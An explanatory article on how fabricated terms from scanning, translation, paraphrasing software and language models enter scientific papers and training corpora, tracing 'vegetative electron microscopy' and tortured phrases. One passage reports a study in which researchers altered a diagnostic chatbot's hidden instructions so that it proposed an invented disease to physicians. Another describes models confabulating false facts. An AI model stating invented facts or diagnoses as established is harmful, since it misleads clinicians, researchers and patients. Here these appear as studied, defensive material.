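# How fabricated terms from machine output spread through scientific literature and training data

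## What a fabricated term is and the route it can travel

Software that scans, translates, paraphrases or generates text sometimes produces names for things that do not exist, and some of those names get into scientific papers. On 19 November 2025, for example, the journal *Scientific Reports* published a paper on machine-learning diagnosis of autism whose central figure contained the meaningless words "Factor Fexcectorn". The article was seemingly written with AI assistance, according to *Medical Frymbial*, an Emory University blog post on the affair, and the editor added a note about its odd content nine days after publication. The journal retracted it in December, according to the withdrawal notice on the preprint, *Bridging the Gap*.

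A fabricated term is a name or phrase that is presented as established but refers to no real method, object, disease or concept. "Factor Fexcectorn" is easy to spot, since anyone who looks at the figure can see that something has gone wrong. More durable terms look plausible. "Vegetative electron microscopy" could pass for a laboratory technique, and even a tortured phrase (a garbled synonym, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence") has the grammar of a technical term.

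In 2026, Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at Lille University Hospital, tested whether physicians would accept a plausible-sounding but invented disease from a diagnostic chatbot. They altered the chatbot's hidden instructions so that it gave "neurocadmiumatosis" as the most likely diagnosis for a brain scan. Of 41 physicians, 18 included it in their own list of candidate diagnoses, according to a report by the Japanese columnist 山下 (2026), *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*. All 18 were among the 26 with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, and none of the 15 with more training accepted it. The 18 had a median confidence of 37% in the invented disease, against 80% in whatever they ranked first, and 15 of them still ranked the correct diagnosis first.

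Fabricated terms are similar to what the philologist Walter Skeat called "ghost-words" in 1886, forms that "have no meaning whatever". hellog's *ghost word* (2025), an entry on a blog about the history of English, reproduces the address in which he coined the word. Skeat excluded ordinary misprints, such as a newspaper's report that Sir Robert Peel had been out with "fiends shooting peasants" rather than friends shooting pheasants. The report was wrong, but "fiends" and "peasants" are real words. A typing error becomes a fabricated term only when somebody takes it for a name, which can easily happen. Most editions of Walter Scott's novel *The Monastery* had "morse" where Scott had written "nurse", and two correspondents of the journal *Notes and Queries* each worked out an etymology for it, one from Old French and the other from Latin.

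A fabricated term refers to nothing, and every author who uses it writes as though someone else had already defined it. A legitimate term is also new when it is coined, so novelty can't distinguish the two, but whoever coins it can identify what it refers to and usually defines it in the first paper.

A deliberate lie requires someone who knows the claim is false. Reference books contain a few such lies. Rupert Hughes ended the dictionary section of his 1903 music encyclopedia with "zzxjoanw", supposedly a Maori word for a drum, which *Ghost Words* (Pearce, 1986) classes as a hoax. A program that outputs a false name has no intention to deceive, and the author who pastes the name into a manuscript may have none either. Neurocadmiumatosis does not fit this pattern neatly, since the experimenters planted it. It therefore cannot show that machines invent diseases, but it can show what people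 do with an invented disease, because a physician who reads the name on a screen cannot tell where it came from.

### Why fluent text need not be true

A language model is a program used to write text and answer questions. It is trained on a large collection of text, called its training corpus, to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the model takes a passage from the corpus, computes a probability for every possible next piece and compares the result with the piece that actually follows. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual piece more probable. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities come close to the patterns of the corpus. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

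Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and got three plausible but wrong titles. A false statement made fluently and without sign of doubt is a confabulation, though most of the literature calls it a "hallucination".

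Their explanation is statistical. Spelling follows patterns that recur all over the corpus, so a model can learn it. Birthdays follow none, and a thousand known birthdays are no help with the next one. Now suppose one uses the model as a judge: any statement to which it gives more than a certain threshold probability counts as valid, and one tests these verdicts on a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random errors. For a model trained on error-free text, Kalai and colleagues proved that

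generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

where V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The last quantity, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those statements really make up. It tends to be small after the first stage of training. The fraction is small too in the case of birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones.

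The same reasoning leads to an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to confabulate on at least 20% of birthdays. That estimate applies to a model that has just learned its corpus. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the tests they use to measure progress give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

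The proof assumes a corpus with no mistakes, so a model can evidently produce a false term that was not in its training data. A false term in a model's output is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the term was in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why learning from a corpus should lead to confabulation about facts that occur there more than once, such as references to books and articles. Chatbots still invent references, so there must be other causes. If repetition helps a model reproduce a true statement accurately, it presumably does the same for a fabricated term that twenty papers have copied, because nothing in the text marks the term as false.

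Developers assemble a corpus from web pages, books, articles and computer code. Much of the web portion comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages that a non-profit gathers with automated software. A paper can enter the corpus through the journal's site, a copy in a repository, or another page that quotes it.

A model can answer from what it learned in training or from retrieval, in which the software looks up documents when a user asks a question and supplies them to the model with the question. If a chatbot repeats a false term from a page it has just retrieved, correcting the page should correct the next answer. A term learned in training stays until developers retrain or replace the model, even if the page is corrected. Users may be unable to tell which source produced an answer, so it matters that none of the chatbots in the dissertation example had searched the web.

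### The route in five steps

A fabricated term can go from a machine into print and back into a machine. Each step needs evidence of its own.

1. **A machine produces the term.** The best evidence is a rerun: someone puts the same page through the same scanning software, or the same sentence through the same translation program, and the term comes out again. A saved log would do. Failing both, investigators can look for a plausible mechanism and check that the term is missing from earlier literature, which makes a machine origin likely and no more than that.

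2. **An author publishes it.** The dated paper is proof enough. It does not show who wrote the sentence, or whether any of the named authors read it. Some papers come from a paper mill, a business that produces fraudulent papers and sells authorship of them. The Transmitter reported that the publisher Hindawi pulled more than 8,000 papers in one year, among them an autism study in a journal that paper mills had overrun.

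3. **Later authors copy it.** Two papers with the same odd phrase are not enough. One wants the dates in the right order and either a citation of the earlier paper or shared wording around the phrase. A second mistake in common is better still.

4. **A corpus collects it.** Somebody has to search the corpus and find the document. If a page was public, Common Crawl may well have captured it, but developers filter what they take from the archive and many do not publish what remains.

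5. **A model repeats it.** The test is a prompt that does not contain the term, with retrieval switched off, and then a comparison: with models trained before the term existed, say, or with a made-up phrase of the same kind that never circulated. Without a comparison, the model may simply be confabulating afresh.

Some evidence suggests that what appears in a model's training data can sway it even against the text it is given. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarises work from 2023 in which models judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models sometimes relied on whether the conclusion occurred in their training data instead of on the premise supplied. This makes it plausible that models repeat a much-copied term for the same reason, but does not establish that they do so for any particular term.

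Claims about the last two steps often go beyond the evidence. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), Michał Brzozowski, who studies invented personal names in machine-written text, says that such text is already feeding back into the models that learn from the web. He may well be right, but this is still an expectation, and measuring it would require searching a corpus and comparing models.

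### Copying before computers

Errors of this kind survived by copying long before language models existed. The best-known case is "dord". The publisher's account, Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary*, traces it to a slip dated 31 July 1931, on which a chemistry consultant had written "D or d" to show that the letter can abbreviate "density". Slips for headwords had spaces between the letters to leave room for stress marks, so whoever handled this one read it as a single word and marked it for bold type. A colleague added a pronunciation. Nobody supplied an etymology, and a later editor, Philip Gove, described the proofreader as "not so alert and suspicious as usual" (quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes).

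*Webster's New International Dictionary*, Second Edition, published in 1934, listed "dord" as a noun in physics and chemistry meaning density. On 28 February 1939, an editor noticed that the entry had no etymology, found out what had happened and wrote an urgent order for a correction. The entry did not disappear completely until 1947, eight years later.

Smithsonian magazine's *As “Dord” Shows, Being in the Dictionary Doesn’t Always Mean Something’s a Word* reports that no physicist or chemist had ever used the word "dord". It survived only because the dictionary containing it was reprinted. It is less clear whether other dictionaries copied it. Snopes asserts that careless compilers did so for years afterwards but names none of them, and Smithsonian magazine repeats the sentence, citing Snopes.

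"Abacot" is the stronger example of an error that passed from book to book. World Wide Words' *Abacot* gives the history that James Murray, the editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, reconstructed. A printer of Hall's *Chronicles* apparently turned "bicocket", a kind of peaked cap, into "abococket". Grafton copied this, Holinshed changed it to "abococke", and Abraham Fleming made it "abacot" in 1587. Spelman put the word in his glossary, and dictionary-makers kept copying it into the nineteenth century, when some of them printed a picture of the object. The case is convincing because some writers added their own mistakes to the one they copied, and the altered spellings show the order of copying.

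Murray rejected the word in 1882: "There is not, never was, such a word". In 2011 his successors gave it an ordinary entry, with 13 citations from 1548 to 1951. Lexicographers can do this because use is what makes a word, but a made-up disease or method of microscopy does not come into existence however often people use its name.

### Three explanations for one oddity

Two papers can contain the same strange phrase without one having copied the other, because both may have taken it from a common source. *Kenkyūsha's New Japanese-English Dictionary* translated *kusege*, frizzy or unruly hair, as "vicious hair" in its editions from 1918 to 1974, and a Tokyo hospital later advertised a treatment for "kinky or vicious hair" in *Newsweek*. Any two people who looked the word up could have printed the phrase independently. In science, the common source might be a badly scanned article or a paper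 mill's template.

With software, two authors who have never read the same page can independently get the same invention by sending similar requests to the same model, a possibility Murray did not have to consider. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked one version of Anthropic's model Claude for the biography of a fictional expert 30 times, and the name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of the replies. At that rate, two strangers who each asked once would both get her name about 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66). Finding it in two papers would therefore be weak evidence that their authors had been in contact.

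Copying, a common source and independent generation leave different traces. An author who copies tends to carry over nearby wording and mistakes. If two papers share a common source, the earlier one will usually contain mistakes that the later one lacks, and finding the source confirms this explanation. If software produced the phrase independently, the surrounding text need not match, and the same program should produce the phrase again on request. These explanations can also combine. Two models may tend to produce the same name because their developers trained them on overlapping text, which is then an indirect common source.

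What a correction can achieve also depends on the explanation. Correcting the first paper may stop people from copying the phrase, but the program that produced it can produce it again for someone else.

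## Where "vegetative electron microscopy" came from and how it spread

Investigators have proposed all three explanations for "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that about twenty papers use as the name of a laboratory technique that does not exist. The phrase resembles "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique in which an instrument sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample to build an image of its surface. Bacteriologists use "vegetative" for cells that are growing rather than dormant spores, and botanists use it for the parts of a plant not involved in sexual reproduction, such as leaves and stems.

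Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute "vegetative electron microscopy" to "a remarkable coincidence of unrelated errors". One error came from scanning old articles and the other, apparently, from translating Farsi. The researchers also tested whether language models had learned the phrase. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of their account than for others.

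### Two columns read as one

A 1959 article by Strange in *Bacteriological Reviews*, printed in two columns, has the phrase "vegetative cell wall" in the left column. Directly opposite the word "vegetative", the right column has "electron microscopy", which belongs to a different sentence. If software that converts the scanned page into text misses the gap between the columns, it reads straight across the page and produces "vegetative electron microscopy".

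Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that the phrase came from this article. His suggestion became widely known in February 2025 through *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a report by Retraction Watch, a website that covers retracted papers. He was speculating, but the scanning error itself is well supported. Retraction Watch reproduced the page, where the words appear side by side. The article also comes up in a Google search for the phrase, and a reader of the site found it the same way in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature. If those were searches for the exact phrase, Google's copy of the text must run the columns together.

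Snoswell and colleagues report the same fault in a second article from the same journal and decade. This is probably less of a coincidence than it sounds, because bacteriologists in the 1950s had good reason to write about vegetative cells and electron microscopes on the same page.

A reader of such a scan normally sees a picture of the page with its columns intact. The false phrase exists only in the text the software extracted, so an author is very unlikely to have picked it up by reading Strange's article. It would have to reach a new paper through other software, such as a search engine or a language model trained on the extracted text.

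### One dot in Farsi

The earliest papers that Snoswell and colleagues mention are two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, which use "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts. The Farsi words for "scanning", روبشی (*robeshi*), and "vegetative", رویشی (*royeshi*), differ only in the third letter, which is *b* in the first and *y* in the second. In the middle of a word, Persian script writes *b* as a small stroke with one dot below it and *y* as the same stroke with two dots. The letters are also next to each other on the standard Persian keyboard. A typist who hits the wrong key produces another correctly spelled word, which a spelling checker will not flag and a translation program will correctly translate as "vegetative".

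A Reddit commenter first proposed this explanation. Readers then brought it to the comment section of Retraction Watch, where one of them said they spoke no Persian and hoped an expert would check it. The Reddit commenter also described a similar error in Chinese. Machine translation had sometimes turned a political slogan about cultivating morality and educating people into "Khalid ents", because two of its characters can be read as a foreign name and another also means "tree".

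Snoswell and colleagues adopted the Farsi explanation, qualified it with "appears to be", and illustrated it with a Google Translate screenshot. The screenshot shows that the mistake would be easy to make. To prove the explanation, they would need a Persian draft with the wrong letter in it or a translation program that turns the correctly spelled word into "vegetative", and they offer neither.

The circumstantial evidence is fairly good, though. Most of the papers that Magazinov found had authors from Iran, and in at least two cases the authors evidently meant "scanning". *Photodegradation of ibuprofen laden-wastewater using sea-mud catalyst/H2O2 system* (2022), about removing a painkiller from hospital wastewater, uses the odd phrase, but its abstract lists "SEM-mapping" among the methods, and SEM is the usual abbreviation for scanning electron microscopy. The other case is a 2022 article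 by Rabiee and colleagues on silver and gold nanoparticles. Its *Correction* (2024) replaced "vegetative" with "scanning" and gave Iranian affiliations for most of the authors. That both papers meant "scanning" is only weak evidence, since scanning and transmission electron microscopy are the two main kinds and a nonsense word in that position was likely to have replaced one of them.

A Retraction Watch reader pointed to a third case, a 2020 article on the website of an Iranian journal. The phrase is in the methods part of the English abstract on the web page, but another reader found that the article's PDF does not have it. Somebody seems to have prepared the two abstracts separately, which would fit either a translation error or a typing error.

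### From one comment to 22 papers

The ibuprofen paper went online on 3 October 2022 in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, a Springer Nature journal. The next month, a Russian chemist using the pseudonym "Paralabrax clathratus" noted the phrase on PubPeer, where readers comment on published papers. He also told Magazinov, who searched Google Scholar for the phrase, got several hits and flagged some of them on PubPeer.

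The phrase had become a fingerprint, a known odd phrase that investigators search for to find suspect papers. Finding it also led to other irregularities. Nicholas Wise, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, matched the ibuprofen paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale. The Spanish newspaper *El País* mentioned the phrase in 2023, and it was later added to the list used by the Problematic Paper Screener, a tool that searches the literature for such fingerprints.

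*Agricultural wastes* (Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues, 2023), a review of ways to extract cellulose, used the phrase again. Elsevier put it online on 12 December 2023, more than a year after the first comment on PubPeer. Anyone who searched for the phrase could presumably have found the objection, but an author or reviewer has no reason to look up a term that sounds familiar.

In February 2025, Retraction Watch counted nearly two dozen articles containing "vegetative electron microscopy" or "vegetative electron microscope". On 15 April, Snoswell and colleagues put the number at 22, also from Google Scholar. This figure is approximate because Google Scholar can return the 1959 scan along with papers that actually contain the phrase, and Snoswell and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the old articles. Google Scholar also misses any paper whose full text Google has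 not indexed.

They write that the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, which led them to examine language models. But they give no yearly figures, and with only 22 papers in total, a few from one paper mill would be enough to produce a rise.

### A retraction, two corrections and a defence

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024. According to Retraction Watch, the publisher said it had found problems in "a number of articles, including this one". It listed compromised peer review, inappropriate or irrelevant references, nonstandard phrases "or not being in scope of the journal". Readers can't tell from the notice which of these problems the ibuprofen paper had, because the last item is joined to the list by "or".

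The publisher gave the same list in its *Retraction Note* (2024) for a review of graphene-based materials by Shaheen, Khan and colleagues, published in the same journal. One co-author disagreed with the retraction. So the list was standard text for a batch of papers, and Springer Nature's retraction was not a finding that vegetative electron microscopy doesn't exist. The batch was probably large, given that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged 78 papers in this journal alone.

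MDPI, the publisher of the nanoparticle article, issued a *Correction* dated 11 June 2024. According to the *Correction*, the authors themselves had raised concerns about terminology and citations. They replaced "vegetative", changed "extracellular cells" to "extracellular membrane", removed 23 irrelevant references and replaced seven more. They said none of this affected their scientific conclusions. The notice clarifies what the authors meant but does not explain how the phrase got into the article.

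Elsevier at first defended the phrase. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief had confirmed it as "a way of conveying 'electron microscopy of vegetative structures'" and was content with the shortened version. This explanation does not fit the paper, because Saberi-Riseh and colleagues had used the phrase when discussing cellulose that bacteria make from date syrup. Magazinov asked sarcastically whether bacterial cellulose now counted as a vegetative structure. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal.

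Elsevier later issued a correction, as Snoswell and colleagues and Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* both report. In the earlier defence, the editor had worked out what the phrase might mean even though it had no history, as two correspondents of *Notes and Queries* once did for "morse". If his explanation had stood, later papers could have cited it as a definition, and it would have been much harder to show that the term had no meaning.

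### What the models could complete

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave a model snippets of the original 1950s articles and checked whether the model continued with "vegetative electron microscopy" or with something sensible. In Strange's article, for instance, the correct word after "vegetative" is "cell". They repeated the test with models of different ages.

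Google's 2018 model BERT and OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently, as did later models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

For one version of GPT-3.5, the researchers also ranked the possible continuations by the probability that the model gave them. The 17 most likely completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy", and the researchers report these as 2.2 times more likely than the next candidate. The nonsense term was therefore clearly the most likely completion, but the ratio doesn't show how often the model would produce it. Probabilities of 66% and 30% have a ratio of 2.2, and so do 2.2% and 1%. The researchers published no such figure for GPT-3, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

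They call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error preserved in training corpora and reproduced by models, and write that it "may now be permanently embedded in AI knowledge bases". They found it in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so it survived in models from two companies several years after GPT-3. Both companies have since replaced those models, and the result may not hold for the models of 2026. A new test would also be harder to interpret, because newer corpora probably contain the many articles from 2025 about the phrase being nonsense. A model might still complete the old passage with the phrase but explain, if asked, that the technique does not exist.

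The prompts are a larger problem. A model that continues a passage from a badly scanned article with the exact words of the scan has most likely memorised that text. This is good evidence that the extracted text was in its training corpus, but much weaker evidence that the model would suggest the term to someone writing a new paper, because a model can reproduce a memorised passage without using its terms elsewhere.

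Testing whether a model uses the term in new writing would require prompts unrelated to the 1950s articles. An experimenter could give the model an unfinished sentence from a methods section about examining a catalyst's surface, then record how often it wrote "vegetative" where "scanning" belongs. The experimenter could compare that rate with the rate for an equally odd adjective that never circulated in the phrase, such as "nocturnal". If the model wrote "vegetative" much more often than "nocturnal", it would have learned the phrase as a term and not only as part of one page of *Bacteriological Reviews*.

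### From GPT-3 to Common Crawl

In Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, Kevin Witzenberger, one of the three researchers, explained why they concluded that GPT-3 most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. GPT-3 produces the phrase but older models do not, so it must have entered the training data between those models and GPT-3. OpenAI had stated in its paper on GPT-3 that it used Common Crawl, and the researchers compared this with what they knew of the other models' training data.

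This is a reasonable guess, and the result for Claude 3.5 supports it somewhat. Anthropic trained that model separately from OpenAI's, so a public archive that many developers use would explain why both companies' models learned from the same bad scan. But the old and new models differ in more than their training corpus. GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data, so GPT-2 might have failed to continue the passage even if it had been trained on it. BERT is also a poor comparison because Google trained it to fill in missing words within a text, not to continue one. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on books, Wikipedia and another collection of web pages, and the scan could have come from one of those instead.

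Snoswell and colleagues did not search Common Crawl for the badly scanned article. They point out that the archive holds millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large technology companies have the resources to search, and that OpenAI will not give precise details of its training data.

### How the later papers may have got the phrase

The Queensland team's test supports only part of Magazinov's theory, although Freethink wrote that the team had "seemingly proven" it. Magazinov suggested that software had misread the 1959 article, that a language model had learned the phrase from it, that somebody had used the model to generate text for a paper, and that members of the same Iranian network of fraudsters had then plagiarised that text. The test supports the first two claims but has no bearing on the others, because it did not involve the papers.

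The dates are a problem for the theory. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3, so none of the models that completed the passage put the phrase into them. The 2017 paper also predates BERT and GPT-2. The ibuprofen paper went online eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-3 was already available through various writing tools and could have been used, but drafting papers with it was not yet common. Of the known papers, the December 2023 cellulose review is the most likely to have involved a chatbot, but at least two of its authors were based in Iran, so a slip in Farsi would explain the phrase equally well.

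Most of the papers Magazinov found had Iranian authors, which also favours the Farsi explanation. If models had been suggesting the phrase to scientists in general, we would expect it in papers from China, India, Brazil and other countries where researchers use software to write English. Even if a model produced the phrase once and copying within one network kept it in Iran, as Magazinov could reply, the model would explain only the first of the papers. A mistyped letter could have started the same copying, and something other than GPT-3 must have started it for the papers before 2020.

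Some authors probably copied the phrase from other papers in any case. The ibuprofen paper and the nanoparticle article share a co-author, the Spanish scientist Rafael Luque, who did not answer Retraction Watch's questions. Their shared co-author does not show who introduced the phrase into either paper. The cellulose paper is a review, so its authors may have taken the term from a study they were summarising. Comparing the review with the sources it cites for that passage would be a simple way to check.

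Two other checks need no access to a training corpus. The first is to look for papers that contain both "vegetative electron microscopy" and "extracellular cells", which appear in the same paragraph of the nanoparticle article. Such papers probably share text with it. The second tests the Farsi explanation. Farsi also uses *robeshi* in the names of other techniques, such as differential scanning calorimetry, which measures how a material takes up heat. If one wrong letter is enough to produce "vegetative electron microscopy", some Iranian papers should mention "differential vegetative calorimetry", which a misread page of *Bacteriological Reviews* would not explain.

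## How tortured phrases are made and how they are found

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is one of thousands of fingerprints that the Problematic Paper Screener searches for. Most of the others have a clearer origin in paraphrasing software, which people use to disguise text they have copied. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, retracted nearly 100 conference papers over such phrases, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). One of the papers used "savvy lattices" for "smart grids" and "shrewd homes" for "smart homes".

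*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave the phenomenon its name. Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé are computer scientists in Toulouse and Grenoble. Magazinov, an engineer, later suggested that "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article. A specialist can work out the established term behind nearly every phrase they collected.

### One word at a time

The three researchers reproduced many of the phrases with Spinbot, a website that has rewritten text for free since at least 2011. Cabanac calls such programs "text spinners". In a comment quoted in Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*, he describes them as running a basic algorithm that swaps some words for synonyms from a thesaurus. Spinbot's website does not explain its technology, but the output shows roughly what it does. Cabanac and colleagues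 entered one proverb several times and got these results:

| Input | The | road | to | hell | is | paved | with | good | intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | The | way | to | damnation | is | cleared | with | sincere | goals |
| Run B | The | way | to | hellfire | is | cleared | with | honest | goals |
| Run C | The | way | to | hellfire | is | cleared | with | well meaning | goals |
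| Run D | The | way | to | damnation | is | cleared | with | well meaning | goals |

Another run returned the sentence unchanged. In the four runs shown here, the program replaced five of the nine words and left the short grammatical ones alone. "Way" is a fair substitute for "road", but "cleared" is a poor one for "paved". The thesaurus presumably pairs them because "paving the way" and "clearing the way" mean the same thing. The program doesn't check context, so it makes the swap even though the idiom has nothing to do with this road.

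Replacing each word with a synonym can make a technical term unrecognisable, because its meaning belongs to the whole phrase. A random forest, for example, is a statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. A program that looks up "random" and "forest" separately produces "arbitrary timberland" or "irregular backwoods", which readers can't connect to decision trees unless they already know the original term. "Ant colony", which also names a method of optimisation, became "subterranean insect settlement". In a medical paper, "magnetic resonance" became "attractive resonance", and a treatment was said to reduce "dreariness" instead of morbidity.

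Abbreviations cause a different error. One paper in the 2021 study contains a rewritten abstract in which NLP (natural language processing) became "Neuro-Linguistic Programming" and CNN (a type of neural network) became "Cable News Network". Numbers tend to stay the same. Another abstract in the same paper gave five accuracy figures to two decimal places, and all five were unchanged, so anyone looking for the source could have searched for them.

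Plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin and iThenticate mainly look for matching strings of words, according to *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (Maiti, Panth and Satapathy, 2025). None of the four rewritten proverbs shares even two consecutive words with the original, so a checker that looks for runs of identical words would find nothing, although anyone comparing the sentences can tell that one comes from the other.

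Plagiarism Today's *Using Tortured Phrases to Spot Problematic Papers* warned that odd phrases very often point to translation problems. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, replies that researchers who are not native English speakers tend to know the terms of their own field. An experiment by Cabanac and colleagues provides a better answer, because they put the correct terms into Spinbot and got back the tortured phrases in their collection.

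### *Microprocessors and Microsystems*

Cabanac and colleagues found their first tortured phrases by chance while reading recent papers, then used those to find more. On 25 May 2021, they searched for 30 of them in Dimensions, a database that indexes the full text of academic publications. The journal with the most matching articles was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier title founded in 1976.

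They then collected 1,078 of its articles, published between February 2018 and June 2021. The median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days in the volumes up to the end of 2020 and 25 days in early 2021, when the journal was publishing nearly three times as many articles as a year before. Of the 404 papers accepted in under 30 days, 394 had authors in mainland China, compared with only 58 of the 615 that took more than 40 days. Thirty papers had the same dates of submission, revision and acceptance, give or take a day.

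The researchers also ran 389 of the quickly accepted abstracts through a detector for text written by GPT-2. It scored 81% of them above 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of 139,236 abstracts from other Elsevier articles of that year. However, it also scored 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts above 0.9 after they were translated into English with Google Translate. A high score is therefore evidence that some software processed the text, but doesn't show which software. The team suspected language models at the time, but Cabanac no longer suspects them as the source of tortured phrases.

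Reading the papers gave more conclusive evidence. An article on nursing after heart valve replacement contained a circuit diagram for a water leak detector, with a garbled version of the text that accompanied it on an electronics website. An article on landscape planning referred to a theorem that it never stated. In a paper on finance, software seems to have rewritten even the reference list, where one entry lists "W. Melody, W. Tune, W. Song" as authors.

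Cabanac and colleagues estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles. By mid-June 2021, nobody had commented on PubPeer about any of the 1,078 articles. Plagiarism Today reported that Elsevier attached expressions of concern to some 400 articles in six special issues and blamed a "configuration error" that had let them bypass part of the editorial process. The screener has since flagged 409 of the journal's articles for tortured phrases, and Elsevier has retracted 388 of them.

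### From a list of phrases to a comment on PubPeer

The Problematic Paper Screener automates the search that led to this journal, starting from a list of fingerprints. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) reports that the list had 276 tortured phrases in October 2021. By February 2026 the list had more than 8,000. Volunteers propose new phrases through a feedback form or in PubPeer comments, and the administrators add those likely to cause few false alarms.

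Many of these phrases are ordinary terms in other contexts. One version of the list, the Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, gives the number of papers that each entry retrieves. "Brain organization", a tortured form of "neural network", retrieves 25,353, many of which are presumably about actual brains. "Corvus corone", which may be a tortured form of "crow search algorithm", is also the Latin name of the carrion crow, and it retrieves 4,621.

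The administrators therefore attach conditions to some entries. "Bosom" counts only if "breast" also appears in the paper, and "malignant growth" only if "cancer" does. This works because spinners are inconsistent and leave some words alone, as the unchanged proverb shows, so a rewritten paper is likely to contain both the correct term and its replacement. Another condition matches words that are close together but not adjacent. With a window of five words, a fingerprint for "A B C" also catches "A z B y C".

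The screener submits these fingerprints to Dimensions, which covers about 130 million publications, and counts how many different ones each paper contains. A paper now appears on the public list if it has at least five tortured phrases, or one that could hardly have an innocent explanation, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, 3% of papers with at least one tortured phrase meet this threshold. Since the public list has over 26,000 papers, about 900,000 must contain at least one, and most of those surely involve no wrongdoing.

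A person then has to read the paper. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) describes how an analyst extracts the suspect passages, checks whether anyone has already reported the paper on PubPeer, and posts a comment if nobody has. The comment is public, so the authors can answer it and the publisher can act on it. Reviewing papers is slower than flagging them. As of October 2021, volunteers had judged 744 of the 2,088 papers on the screener's lists to be problematic, and the other 1,344 had not yet been reviewed.

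*Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022), a profile for the French research organisation CNRS, reports that at least 98% of papers with two or more tortured phrases turned out to be plagiarism when reassessed. The profile does not give the number of papers the team checked. The screener also searched for only 550 phrases then. It now searches for 8,000, so two accidental matches are much more likely, which is probably why the threshold for the public list is now higher. The 98% figure should not be applied to today's screener at a threshold of two phrases, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for five.

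Cabanac told The Transmitter that a single odd phrase may be a coincidence or reflect someone's difficulty with English. The retracted paper covered in its article *Publisher retracts autism paper after spotting ‘tortured phrases’*, on predicting autism with machine learning, had 25 such phrases.

### How many papers, and how many retractions

Using the two-phrase threshold, the screener found 416 papers published in 2018, 638 in 2019, 1,135 in 2020 and more than 1,500 in 2021, according to Hautemulle. A growing fingerprint list can't directly explain the rise, because the team used the same criterion for every year. It may explain a little of it indirectly, since volunteers who mostly read new papers will mostly collect phrases from new papers.

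Nearly 6 million articles appeared in 2021, so fewer than 3 in 10,000 were affected. *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science*, a French slide presentation with figures from October 2023, reports that 68% of the affected articles had Indian affiliations and 9% had Chinese ones. *Microprocessors and Microsystems* was therefore not typical, since almost all of its fast-tracked papers were Chinese.

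The running total had reached 11,945 papers in October 2023 and 18,582 in early 2025. By 21 September 2026, the 50 publishers at the top of the Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* had a combined 26,346 flagged papers. These totals cover all years of publication and rise whenever someone adds a phrase that occurs in old papers, so they don't measure how many such papers appear each year.

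Publishers have retracted 9,327 of the 26,346, or 35%. In early 2025 the figure was about 2,900 of 18,582, or 16%. The seven publishers with the most flagged papers differ enormously:

| Publisher | Flagged papers | Retracted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
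| Wiley | 1,269 | 511 | 40% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |
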